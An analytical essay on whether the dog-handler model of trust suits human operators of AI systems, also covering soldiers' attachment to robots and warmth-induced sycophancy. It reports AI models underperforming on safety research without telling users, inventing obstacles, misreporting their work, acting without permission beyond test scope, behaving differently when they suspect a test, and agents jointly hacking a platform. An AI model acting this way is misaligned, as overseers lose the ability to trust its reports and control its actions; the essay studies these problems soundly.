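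The first step, that AI systems can be unpredictable, is sound. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, someone who watched five runs would have about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

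But engineers can inspect an AI model in ways that a handler cannot inspect a dog. They can run it thousands of times, restore an earlier version, and examine its written reasoning and internal activity. They may still be unable to explain a particular output, as Nadella points out, but they can measure how often the model fails under chosen conditions. An operator's trust therefore does not have to depend on either complete transparency or a feel for the machine.

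**Safe work with animals.** The second step is weaker than it looks. The explosives teams that Karpinsky and colleagues tested all fell short of the US standard, and in the false-alert experiment handlers' beliefs influenced where their dogs alerted. Organisations also prevent harm by limiting what dogs can do, with leashes, muzzles and searches of one place at a time. An AI agent with a company's passwords could do far more harm than a dog before its supervisor noticed. The record of working animals therefore supports strict limits at least as well as it supports familiarity.

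**Familiarity.** Wood supports the third step partly by observing that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about animal behaviour. This shows that familiarity raises trust, but the owners may be overtrusting. Wood concedes in a footnote that they do not always predict their animals' behaviour better than the psychologist would, though he thinks they can tell when something is wrong. Billings and colleagues cite the killer whale Tilikum, which killed its trainer during a show at Sea World in 2010, as a reminder that daily contact does not make an animal's behaviour fully predictable.

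They also divide trust in an animal into knowing how it will respond and trusting one's own ability to interpret it. Over years of contact, a handler's confidence in her reading of the animal may grow faster than her accuracy.

Cohen and colleagues describe how airport dog handlers often work only with particular dogs, while X-ray operators rotate between machines and base their trust on what they expect of the technology in general. This makes sense because dogs differ from one another more than scanners of the same type do. Similarly, someone supervising an AI system needs to know the version and the kind of task, but gains little from always working with the same copy.

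### Shared faults and missing signs

If copies of an AI system are interchangeable, a fault in one is probably present in all of them. Wood recognises this as a difference from animals, because a mistake in a networked AI system can spread across many weapons. A dog's mistake usually has a cause in its immediate surroundings and doesn't spread to other dogs.

Suppose 100 drones each have to recognise one ambulance a day, and each gets it wrong 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, about two drones will be wrong on a typical day, and all 100 will practically never fail on the same day. Now suppose all their errors come from a single shared flaw, which a certain kind of glare triggers on 2% of days. The average is still two errors a day, but on those days every drone fails. An operator who has watched her drone for 50 days has a 36% chance of never having seen it fail, and her colleagues'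 experience with the other 99 drones adds no information if they flew on the same days.

Copies of an AI system can also act together, in numbers too large for anyone to supervise as a handler supervises a dog. Financial Express reports that in July 2026 more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI behaved unexpectedly and jointly hacked into Hugging Face, an open-source platform.

Networking also helps, because when one operator discovers a flaw, engineers can warn everyone who uses that version and perhaps correct every copy at once. A handler's knowledge of her dog helps only the next person who works with that dog.

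Wood notes that fear or frenzy can make an animal err, while an AI system may fail because of bad training data, a programming error, electronic warfare or data that an enemy has corrupted. Fear usually shows in an animal's body, but a drone that receives a false position signal may fly smoothly towards the wrong place, and its status display may look normal because it depends on the same signal. To detect the error, the operator needs an independent check of the drone's position, such as a landmark in the camera picture.

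People can read some of the signs of an animal they don't know, because humans and other mammals evolved some of the same responses, including fear, fatigue and a drive to protect themselves. Billings and colleagues point out that riders expect even a well-trained horse to shy or bolt at times, and that robots have no such instincts. People therefore have some idea of how an unfamiliar horse will fail, but no comparable starting point for a new machine. Language models are a partial exception because they learn from human writing, and some of their failures resemble human ones closely enough that a supervisor might anticipate them. The supervisor might also guess wrong, because a model can write what a person would write for different reasons.

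### Updates

An AI system can change overnight, whereas a handler's knowledge of her dog goes out of date slowly, as the dog ages or picks up bad habits, and she is usually there to see it happen.

A new version of an AI system may be better at its work but worse at staying within its limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. The model had improved in some areas, but OpenAI held it back because in testing it sometimes continued with tasks without asking permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. An operator used to its predecessor might have needed weeks to notice the difference.

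Some changes are small enough to pass such tests. According to OpenAI's safety report on the next version, quoted by the AI commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. If the earlier version always mentioned failed tests, an operator who has learned to rely on its reports will assume the tests passed when the new version mentions no failures.

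An explosives dog that changes handlers must certify again, and an operator's experience with one version of a model should likewise count only provisionally towards trusting the next. An organisation that controls its own software can keep the old version until it has tested the new one, an option that dog handlers lack.

### Covert underperformance in GPT-6 Astra

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research and did not tell its users. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, describes the test. Researchers changed only the names, comments and documentation in the code, so that the same task looked like research on making AI either safer or more capable. They graded the work against a list of items hidden from the model. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities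 framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap.

The way the problem came to light gives Wood some support, because people who worked with Astra evidently sensed that something was wrong. According to the passages that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers using Astra noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. The company's automated monitors had not flagged this as misalignment. One project stalled for days until the team switched to another model.

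They could confirm it only by comparing Astra's safety work with its other work. An operator who gave Astra only safety work would have seen what looked like a model struggling with hard problems. Even with both kinds of task and a perfect grader, she would need roughly 490 independent items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. People probably noticed only because the invented obstacles were easier to spot than the average loss of quality.

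Astra's written reasoning contained a faint sign that an experienced reader might have learned to use. When OpenAI excluded runs with an open refusal, the gap was still 5 percentage points. Excluding runs where the reasoning stated a decision to withhold help reduced it only to 4.7. It fell to 0.75 points once the researchers also removed every run whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. Such doubt may be the closest equivalent here to the change in a dog's behaviour before its trained alert.

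Ethical doubt would be a poor warning sign of underperformance because it is much more common. In everyday use at OpenAI, ethical doubt appeared in 7.9% of safety-related requests, while an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user appeared in 0.25%, or about one for every 30 cases of doubt. The true rate of underperformance may be higher, since most underperformance in the experiment occurred without a stated decision, but nobody knows by how much.

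OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was deliberately obstructing safety research and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, so a supervisor who responded to doubtful work with a stern reminder would probably have made the problem worse. The gap also changed during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It was close to zero early on and grew to 6 points as training continued. A handler who got to know Astra at the start would have correctly concluded that it treated both kinds of research alike, but that conclusion would later have become wrong.

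### Models that suspect a test

Experience gained during training can mislead if a model behaves differently when it appears to be under test, even if the model does not change afterwards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's tools linked the model's internal signs of suspecting a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent model, was 36%. Anthropic acknowledges that this affects its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema criticizes the company for barely estimating whether the suspicion makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

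*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's models were tempted to take a shortcut. In some runs, an added line told the models that they were in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is also relevant to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards (thezvi, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it tentative and tested this change in only one environment, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

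If the finding held more widely, an operator who watched 100 runs that the model classified as tests would see about seven shortcuts, then about 34 in the next 100 runs of ordinary work. Watching 1,000 test runs would only make her more certain of the wrong figure. Colleagues who had used Fable 5.1 could give her outdated advice by truthfully telling her that announcing a test had made little difference with that model.

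In a fair test of a dog, the answers are hidden from everyone present. Testing an AI system is harder because the evaluator has to hide the fact that it is a test. The model processes every word of the scenario, so any artificial detail may reveal the test.

The value of familiarity gained in training therefore depends on the machine. A vehicle-recognition program cannot tell a trial from a mission, so what a future operator learns in training about the errors it makes in fog will also help her on missions. With a language-model agent, she can still learn which tasks are beyond its skill, but she learns less about whether it will stay within its permissions when nothing suggests a test. To judge that, she needs records of its ordinary work.

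### The sincerity problem

Wood regards sincerity as the facet of trust least likely to carry over. He thinks that dogs and people can show each other sincerity, and that this supports the other facets of trust. He is unsure how an AI system could be sincere. Engineers can program it to give the right cues, but a handler who sees those cues as mere programming may trust it less.

He probably overstates how reliable dogs are in this respect, since even a devoted dog may give a false alert to get its reward. But a dog has few ways to mislead its handler; it cannot, for example, write an account of its search that leaves out the rooms it skipped.

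A language-model agent can write such an account. Fable 5.2's explanations of its work were persuasive when peralice first read them, and suggested that the graders had wrongly marked the model as cheating. Closer inspection showed that the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described.

It may be a long time before anyone knows whether a model has any inner state to be sincere about, but operators can still check whether its reports match its actions by using an independent record. Matching reports to actions is closer to candour than to sincerity in Wood's sense, and Astra failed to do it, whatever its motives. The AI researcher Neel Nanda, whom thezvi quotes, argued that an aligned model would have told users that it did not want to help. The researchers would then have known to look for another way forward, much as a blind handler does when a guide dog stops.

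### The analogy as a starting point

Wood anticipates most of these differences. He presents the dog as a starting point and lets people drop whatever does not fit machines. He admits that the resulting teams may lack important parts of the bond with an animal.

This is a fair reply to anyone who only lists differences, since every analogy has some. It is less convincing when the argument depends on the part of the analogy that would have to be dropped. Familiarity is central to Wood's argument, and updates, shared faults and sensitivity to testing all weaken it. He also recognises that comparing AI systems to familiar animals might make people scrutinise the systems less or trust them too much, whereas Lum expects the comparison to lower people's expectations. Both effects are plausible, and Wood leaves the question to future psychological research.

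His other reply is that the handler model makes a specific person responsible. A handler who takes the muzzle off a dog answers for what it does next. Likewise, a soldier in charge of an AI system must judge whether the laws of war allow its use and halt a strike if they do not. This is useful because people check more carefully when they know the decision is theirs. Officials said some staff in the Minab strike expected the software to catch outdated records, a duty that a named handler could not have passed on to it.

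It could also be unfair to her. She did not train the model, may not have chosen the update and cannot foresee a fault that nobody has found. Wood answers that handlers should accompany a system from training to repair and have a say in how engineers correct it. An army can arrange this for a weapon it develops itself, but a hospital that rents a language model from its developer cannot give its doctors that involvement. Ryan's concern about letting developers escape blame fully applies there.

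A companion paper, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, offers a firmer basis for responsibility. In it, Wood (2026) defends the use of some weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. He argues that people control such a weapon by setting limits beforehand on where and how it operates. He compares it to a thermostat that he can adjust only in the morning. If he forgets that a colleague with a medical condition is coming, and the cold office makes the colleague ill, he still controlled the thermostat and is responsible for the failure.

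On this account, a commander answers for sending a weapon to a particular area at a particular time, and she needs good evidence that it will keep to the limits rather than a feel for its temperament. The Mythos 5 runs show the danger of relying on intended limits alone, because the testers had left internet access on and the model used it. Nadella also asks for limits that the machine cannot change for itself, so on this point the handler and insider models lead to the same practice.

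### What transfers

| Part of the handler's trust | Does it carry over? | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a capable partner to act unexpectedly at times | Yes | The same model can behave well in most runs and badly in others |
| One person who answers for each use | Yes | She needs the power to refuse or stop it, and developers still answer for faults she could not foresee |
| Limits on where the partner can go and what it can do | Yes | Something outside the model has to enforce them |
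| Tests in which nobody present can give away the answer | With changes | The model should also have no sign that it is under test |
| Familiarity with one partner | With changes | It attaches to a version and a kind of task, and needs renewing after an update |
| Reading signs of trouble | With changes | Independent measurements and records of actions replace posture and movement |
| Heeding a refusal | With changes | An open refusal is useful, but a model may also withhold effort without saying so |
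| Expecting mistakes to stay with one animal | No | Copies share faults and can fail together |
| Understanding through shared instincts | No | Machines have no evolved fear or fatigue, and humanlike words may have unfamiliar causes |
| Taking affection or manner as a sign of sincerity | No | Operators can check only whether reports match actions |

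## Emotional attachment to machines and its effect on decisions

Wood fears that operators who bond with machines the way handlers bond with dogs will find the machines harder to give up. An attached operator might be reluctant to risk the machine, reluctant to doubt its output, or distressed when she loses it, and any of these can happen without the others.

### Stories from bomb disposal

The best-known story is about a robot called Scooby-Doo. *Soldiers bond with battlefield robots* (Rothstein, 2006) reports that the chief executive of the robot maker iRobot told a technology conference that soldiers grieved when a blast destroyed it after 35 successful missions. One of them asked the repair technicians to fix it because it had saved his life. Bioethics Today's *Robots Are a Soldier's Best Friend* quotes an account from the repair shop, where a visibly upset technician brought in a small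 box of its remains and said he wanted Scooby-Doo back, not a new robot. In Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren*, the defence analyst Peter Singer adds that the soldier had tears in his eyes.

Singer also tells of a soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine* quotes another story, about a test of a many-legged robot that cleared mines by setting them off and lost a leg each time. Its builder was delighted with how well it worked. But when the robot was dragging itself along on its last leg, the colonel in command stopped the test, calling it inhumane.

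These anecdotes reached the public second or third hand, and people repeated them because they were striking. None gives the soldier's own account of his reasons. The man who ran under fire may have loved the robot, but he may also have wanted to keep it from insurgents, who Singer reports captured robots for their own use, or to spare his team from a situation where they might have to approach the next bomb on foot. The colonel may never have worked with the mine-clearing robot, so he may have felt sympathy because it looked hurt, without being attached to it. Stopping the test also put nobody in danger.

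The Scooby-Doo story gives some reason to doubt that affection keeps robots out of danger. The soldiers sent the robot on all 35 missions and apparently grew fond of it because it spared them those risks.

Other stories suggest both attachment to robots and a lack of it. *Requiem for a War Robot* (González, 2022) describes a funeral with a 21-gun salute for a robot named Boomer at a US base in Iraq. It also describes a team that so disliked its erratic robot that it deliberately drove the machine over a bomb's pressure plate. Brookings' *Robots at War* (2009) quotes a man who wrote, after the loss of a $150,000 robot, that at least "when a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother."

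### Carpenter's interviews

For her doctoral dissertation, *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel who operated robots. All of them defined a robot as a tool or machine. One soldier said they used robots "because they're expendable". Another said that if his team felt anything towards its robots, it was mostly anger and frustration. Radio links dropped, batteries died, and robots sometimes spun in circles for no apparent reason.

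Several interviewees dismissed the idea of becoming attached to a robot. Yet many spoke of robots in ways they did not speak of their other equipment, and Carpenter found three patterns:

- **An extension of the operator.** Some described the robot as an extra pair of hands. They also said they could tell who was driving it from the way it moved.
- **A mascot or animal.** One man called his robot Fido and looked after it as well as he did his teammates. He knew that if it broke, he would have to do its job.
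- **A humanlike being.** One operator named his robot Elly and coaxed her aloud, calling her "honey", while she pulled explosives apart.

Carpenter calls the resulting tension the Robot Accommodation Dilemma. Operators value and depend on the robot, but its failures irritate them and make them wary of relying on it too much. They know it is a machine, yet it takes a person's place in danger, so they sometimes treat it as more than a machine. They have no settled rules for how to treat it, and they often joke about it. After one man lost a robot to a bomb, someone put up a sign at his base to ask why he had killed it. Another interviewee recalled being angry at the loss of a tool and a little sad, but generally happy that the blast had hit the robot and not his team.

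Carpenter asked about decisions made when a robot was in immediate danger and concluded that the danger did not affect the decisions. Elly's operator gave a more mixed answer. He would always send the robot before a person, and he had spares. But each robot had its own quirks, and after four months with one he did not want to learn another's.

His answer complicates the replacement test for attachment. He didn't see two robots of the same model as identical, so he could have wanted his old one back without feeling any affection for it. A handler who loses a dog has a similar mixture of reasons for wanting it back.

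The interviews are better evidence of what operators feel than of how they decide. The 23 volunteers came largely through social networks and personal contacts, and they described a job in which people learn to set emotion aside. An operator with that training might not notice, or might not admit, that fondness had made them hesitate. Carpenter spoke more confidently to PBS NewsHour, whose *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) quotes her as saying that if you feel emotionally attached to something, "it will affect your decision-making." Her interviews do not support such a general claim, because some operators who spoke fondly of their robots also reported sending them into danger.

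### Reluctance to risk a robot

In *Band of brothers and bolts*, Wen, Stewart and colleagues (2018) measured how empathy for a robot companion changed people's actions during a task, while they still had a choice. Earlier studies had mostly measured reactions only at the end.

In a study described by the University of South Australia (2019), where one of the researchers works, participants carried out simulated missions with either a personified robot or a plain one. Those with the personified robot were 12% less likely to put it at risk of destruction. They worked harder and took more risks themselves to spare it, and they achieved about as much overall as the other group.

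Wen and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the university's account gives neither the number of participants nor a margin of error. It is also unclear whether the 12% is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. If people with the plain robot risked it in 50 of every 100 dangerous situations, for example, people with the personified robot would have risked it in 44 under the first reading and 38 under the second.

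The "personal risk" was also simulated. A player may let her character take a bullet for a robot when she would never do so herself. Carpenter's interviewees weighed their robots against real lives and reported no hesitation. Affection may matter more when protecting the machine does less harm. For example, a pilot who is fond of a drone might send it on a longer, safer route that makes it arrive late.

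Names and histories can make people slower to harm a robot. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to hit a small, insect-like toy robot with a mallet. Some had first read that it was called Frank, was friendly and liked the colour red. Others had read an impersonal account of what "this object" had been doing around the laboratory, and the rest had read nothing. The robot moved about for half the participants and stayed still for the others.

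| Average hesitation before striking | Still robot | Moving robot |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 2.6 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| Either story | 6.5 seconds | 5.1 seconds |

The stories had a clear effect only when the robot stayed still. Across all the robots, each story made people hesitate about two seconds longer, but these differences were barely significant on one-sided tests. On ordinary two-sided tests, differences that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

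People who scored high on a questionnaire about concern for others hesitated for 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 seconds for low scorers. Darling and colleagues take this as a sign that people felt for the robot and were not simply unwilling to break something valuable.

The impersonal history made participants hesitate to hit the toy about as much as the name and personality did. People may therefore become reluctant to harm a machine just because it has a history, which working robots acquire quickly. Scooby-Doo's team had painted the robot's mission record on its head. But participants gained nothing by hitting the toy, whereas an operator sends a robot to a bomb to protect someone. The participants' hesitation does not show that such feelings would outweigh a good reason to put a robot at risk.

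Darling and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartneck and others in which people hesitated much longer to switch off a robot that seemed intelligent, particularly if it was also agreeable. Operators may therefore be more reluctant to switch off a capable, pleasant AI system than a bomb-disposal robot.

Studies of robot abuse also find sympathy for machines, but they are a poor guide to decisions about sacrificing a robot. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating robots and found that whether people gave a robot moral consideration depended on how humanlike it was. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), many participants treated an animal-like robot as a stand-in for a living being, and some thought that a person who mistreated robots would probably mistreat people too. That is a reason to object to cruelty, but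 it hardly applies to a commander who sends a robot into a minefield in place of a soldier.

Other researchers have asked people to choose between robots and humans in imagined dilemmas. *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human* describes an experiment in which people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save humans if they thought the robot had feelings. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives* (2026) reports that preschool children thought it about as appropriate to save a well-behaved robot as a well-behaved human, but more appropriate to save the human when both had behaved badly. We can infer little about trained operators from either result, and the imagined choices had no consequences for the participants.

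There is fairly good evidence that people hesitate to harm a robot once they see it as a character or know its history. The evidence that this hesitation changes decisions when lives are at stake is weak and comes mainly from one preliminary simulation and a few anecdotes.

### Distress at losing a machine

Operators sometimes grieve for robots. Carpenter's interviewees described having such feelings themselves, though one said that losing a robot was not nearly as bad as seeing a friend wounded. Some chatbot users have reacted much more strongly when a developer withdrew a familiar model.

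OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) called the old model a friend of the heart and reported crying all morning. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 after about two weeks' notice.

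*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of a protest against the removal of an AI model. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. One user who ran a creative business called the model a partner and its sudden removal a huge blow. Others objected mainly to losing the choice.

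In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) examined 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. Only 11% cited personalised help or a shared history of working together, but nearly two thirds of those posts also mentioned the relationship. Practical reliance and attachment may therefore often develop together.

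Neither study shows how common such feelings are, because both looked only at posts with the protest's hashtag. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that posted about ten times each. People who simply switched to GPT-5 had little reason to post. Wu also used a language model to sort the posts, and the categories overlap, since a user who says she trusts a model may be praising its accuracy or its companionship.

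Users' complaints that the replacement models were cold and robotic may also have had a basis in fact, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found no earlier published study that had tested them. It also cites a researcher who regards the attachment itself as a safety concern, because people may oppose the withdrawal of a model that responds well to their emotions. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 shows that users' objections can delay a machine's replacement, although attachment was only one of their reasons for objecting.

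Much of this evidence concerns people who turned to a chatbot for comfort. Some called GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and OpenAI said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". An analyst who uses a model at work and has colleagues to talk to may never depend on it for comfort. She is more like the users who had learned GPT-4o's quirks and built their work around them. Like Elly's operator, she could resent a replacement for practical reasons.

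A long deployment could make her more vulnerable. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 people whose relationships with a chatbot generally formed gradually, through continued contact. Loneliness may also contribute. One of Carpenter's interviewees said that his team spent most nights sleeping in their truck, and that a junior member gave the robot a woman's name so that he would have someone to cuddle.

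There is good evidence that some people feel distress when they lose a machine, but these studies do not show how many operators would, or that someone who grieves for one machine will use the next one badly.

### Reluctance to doubt a machine

An operator who likes a machine might stop questioning its output, but there is little direct evidence of this. Carpenter's interviewees named their robots but still distrusted them. In the experiment described earlier that varied a chatbot's warmth, only trust in its competence predicted reliance. The posts about GPT-4o show how users felt about the model, but not whether the fondest users checked its answers less.

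Training a model to be warm may also make it less accurate or more inclined to agree with its user. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five models. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then trained the models on these replies and asked them questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

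| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and a statement about the stakes | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |

To check whether any further training would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be warm.

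Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is to blame. They argue that warm models should be compared with models trained on the original replies, with their tone unchanged. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations and found that training on the original replies hurt performance about as much as training on the warm ones. On the four question sets that both studies used, the warm versions scored on average about 2.4 percentage points higher than the versions trained on the original replies. They attribute most of the decline to a mismatch between casual conversation and the tests.

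The comparison may also hide some of the harm from warmth, because rewriting a reply could improve it in other ways. The models had little room to get worse on the test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because they gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time even before the extra training.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that uniform warmth can make models less honest under pressure. They trained the same models on a smaller set of examples that resembled the tests. In one version every reply was warm, and in the other the tone suited the task, such as a firm tone for correcting a user. Uniform warmth barely changed many scores, but it lowered the three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure by 23, 9 and 13 points. All three did better on that test with the varied tone. The test had only 125 questions, so the smallest drop could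 be due to chance.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) finds a similar pattern without extra training. In nine of 13 models, playing a more agreeable character was associated with more sycophancy, but one of the other four showed a moderate opposite trend. Warmth therefore seems to make some models more sycophantic, though the effect also depends on how developers produce the warmth. Many of the models in these studies are small or old, and Ibrahim and colleagues are uncertain how far their results apply to deployed systems.

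The results for sadness matter most to people who confide in a chatbot when they are upset. The results for mistaken beliefs also apply to ordinary work, even when the user is neither lonely nor fond of the model. If the analyst in the earlier example tells a model that she thinks the shadow in the photograph is a missile launcher, a model that tends to agree with its user may confirm her mistake and make her more confident in it.

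## How far operators should be detached from their machines

Wood's claim that a strong bond makes a machine harder to give up rests on four premises:

1. People work well with an opaque machine only if they know it closely and trust it.
2. Close knowledge and trust produce attachment.
3. Attached operators protect the machine.
4. Armies field such machines partly to lose them in place of people.

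If all four are true, an operator who bonds with her machine defeats part of its purpose. The last premise fits bomb-disposal robots and cheap drones, but not a hospital's diagnostic software, which is not meant to be expendable, so detachment there means being able to overrule or replace the program. Military machines also save labour and reach places that people cannot, and a bond need not interfere with those uses. It is less certain that good teaming leads to attachment, or that attachment leads operators to protect their machines.

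### From trust to attachment

Familiarity is most useful when an operator has only seconds to decide. Wood expects handlers who have trained with a system to develop better gut feelings about it, which can serve as a quick check when there is no time to review the data. But trust can also come from test results, as one of his own examples shows. He imagines an opaque military AI that works as intended under every condition its testers try, and that holds back when a target is unclear. He thinks people could reasonably judge it capable, reliable and even ethical. They could make that judgment without having worked with it.

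Performance trust can therefore grow without attachment, as when a pilot learns to trust her altimeter. The two may be harder to separate when a person works beside one machine for months. Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021), in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, observe that even highly qualified soldiers can grow close to robots over long periods of stressful work. They distinguish explicit anthropomorphism, a considered judgment that a machine has human qualities, from implicit anthropomorphism, an automatic response to how it moves and behaves. Because these are partly independent, a soldier can sincerely call a robot a tool and still respond to it as a comrade, much as Carpenter's interviewees often did.

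Attachment in these cases may come from shared time and danger rather than from trust. Some of Carpenter's operators were fond of robots they distrusted, and people hesitated to hit a toy robot with a history although they had no reason to trust it. If so, an organisation could build trust with less attachment, for example by having operators learn a robot's faults from test records and trials on many copies. An experiment could train one group this way and another through months with a single robot. It could then compare how well each group predicts failures and how readily it puts the robot at risk.

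### When attachment would change a decision

Suppose, for illustration, that a robot is worth 1 unit and has a 30% chance of being destroyed if the operator sends it to a suspicious package. Her attachment adds w to the value she puts on it. If she goes herself, the expected harm is h, measured in the same units. She will send the robot as long as 0.3(1 + w) is less than h, so attachment changes her choice only when w is greater than h/0.3 − 1.

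| Expected harm if she goes herself | She spares the robot if w is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 32.3 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.35 | 0.17 |

If the package is probably a bomb and h is 10, the operator would have to value the robot at more than 33 times its worth to take its place. A modest fondness for the robot is enough to make her go if the package is almost certainly a forgotten suitcase and h is 0.5. The same is true if the 0.5 represents an hour of extra work or a longer route.

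Attachment should therefore appear first as small risks and extra effort, which nobody is likely to record. The simulated missions described earlier fit this pattern, since people with a personified robot worked harder to spare it. Small losses can also add up. Each time the operator accepts 0.5 units of harm to avoid an expected loss of 0.3, she loses a net 0.2 units. After 100 such choices she has lost 20 units, about twice what she would lose by needlessly walking up to one probable bomb.

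An observer cannot conclude that an operator is attached to a robot just because she protects it. If it is the team's only robot, and losing it would force people to approach the next few bombs on foot, it may be worth 34 units instead of 1. Approaching the current bomb herself would then be the better choice even if she felt no attachment to the robot.

The example also assumes that she has time to weigh the options. An operator who is fond of a robot could make the right choice too late. Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023), in *Military robots should not look like a humans*, argue that fondness could slow a soldier's decision to sacrifice a robot or leave it behind, and that a short delay may lead to a death.

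### The case for some bond

Cappuccio and colleagues think armies should use anthropomorphism. They distinguish "hot" scenarios, such as combat, in which people must act fast on what they see, from "cold" ones, such as planning at a desk. In a hot scenario, a soldier has little attention to spare for a status display, so it helps if she can read a machine's intentions from its movements. Drivers already do this when they sense from a car's movements that its driver is about to pull out. A driverless vehicle in a military convoy might confuse the human drivers around it if it gave no such cues.

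They ask for better evidence of the risks of anthropomorphism than of its benefits. They call the evidence that it leads to risky behaviour "scarce, merely anecdotal", which is fair, but they cite no trial to support their own claim that monitoring and training could easily counter any harmful attachment. They also admit that evidence on whether a lack of humanlike cues would disrupt a team is sparse, and rely instead on designers' experience and common sense.

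The benefit they describe also doesn't depend on affection. A driver can read the movements of a stranger's car without caring what happens to it, so designers could make a drone's next move easy to see without giving it a name or a personality. Their expectation that anthropomorphism would matter little in cold scenarios now looks wrong. People who protested against the withdrawal of GPT-4o had become attached to it outside combat, through typed or spoken conversation.

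A bond might also help a team survive mistakes. De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, propose that partners build up "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that rises with each positive act between them and falls with each negative one. The idea draws on John Gottman's research on couples, in which those with more positive than negative exchanges tended to have better outcomes. In the theory, the more goodwill a team has, the better it can withstand a failure. A robot could also deliberately raise trust that is too low by explaining or apologising, or "dampen" trust that is too high by warning that it may do badly or by asking for help.

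De Visser and colleagues offer these ideas as propositions to test. One is that teams with more goodwill will make fewer formal agreements, which can include rules about how far members check each other's work. They see this as a less controlling atmosphere, but it could also hide errors. In the earlier checking example, checking is worthwhile when a machine errs in more than 2.5% of cases. Suppose it errs in 4%, and the operator excuses half of its errors as bad luck. She will think the rate is 2% and stop checking. Over 1,000 cases, she will then lose 4,000 units to uncaught errors, compared with 2,800 if she checked everything.

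Goodwill is useful when it keeps an operator from abandoning a good machine after one embarrassing mistake. In the trivia tournament, however, teams muted their AI agents too late about four times as often as too early. More goodwill would probably have made most of those teams even slower to mute them. An operator can reduce this risk by recording the errors she forgives, so that her patience does not distort her estimate of how often the machine fails.

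### Whether to call a machine a teammate

Wood wants operators to see AI systems as teammates because he thinks it is risky, and perhaps negligent, to use an unpredictable system like a hammer. He also hopes that involving handlers in repairs will create lasting camaraderie and trust based on more than performance. This is hard to reconcile with his wish that handlers not place undue moral weight on their machines.

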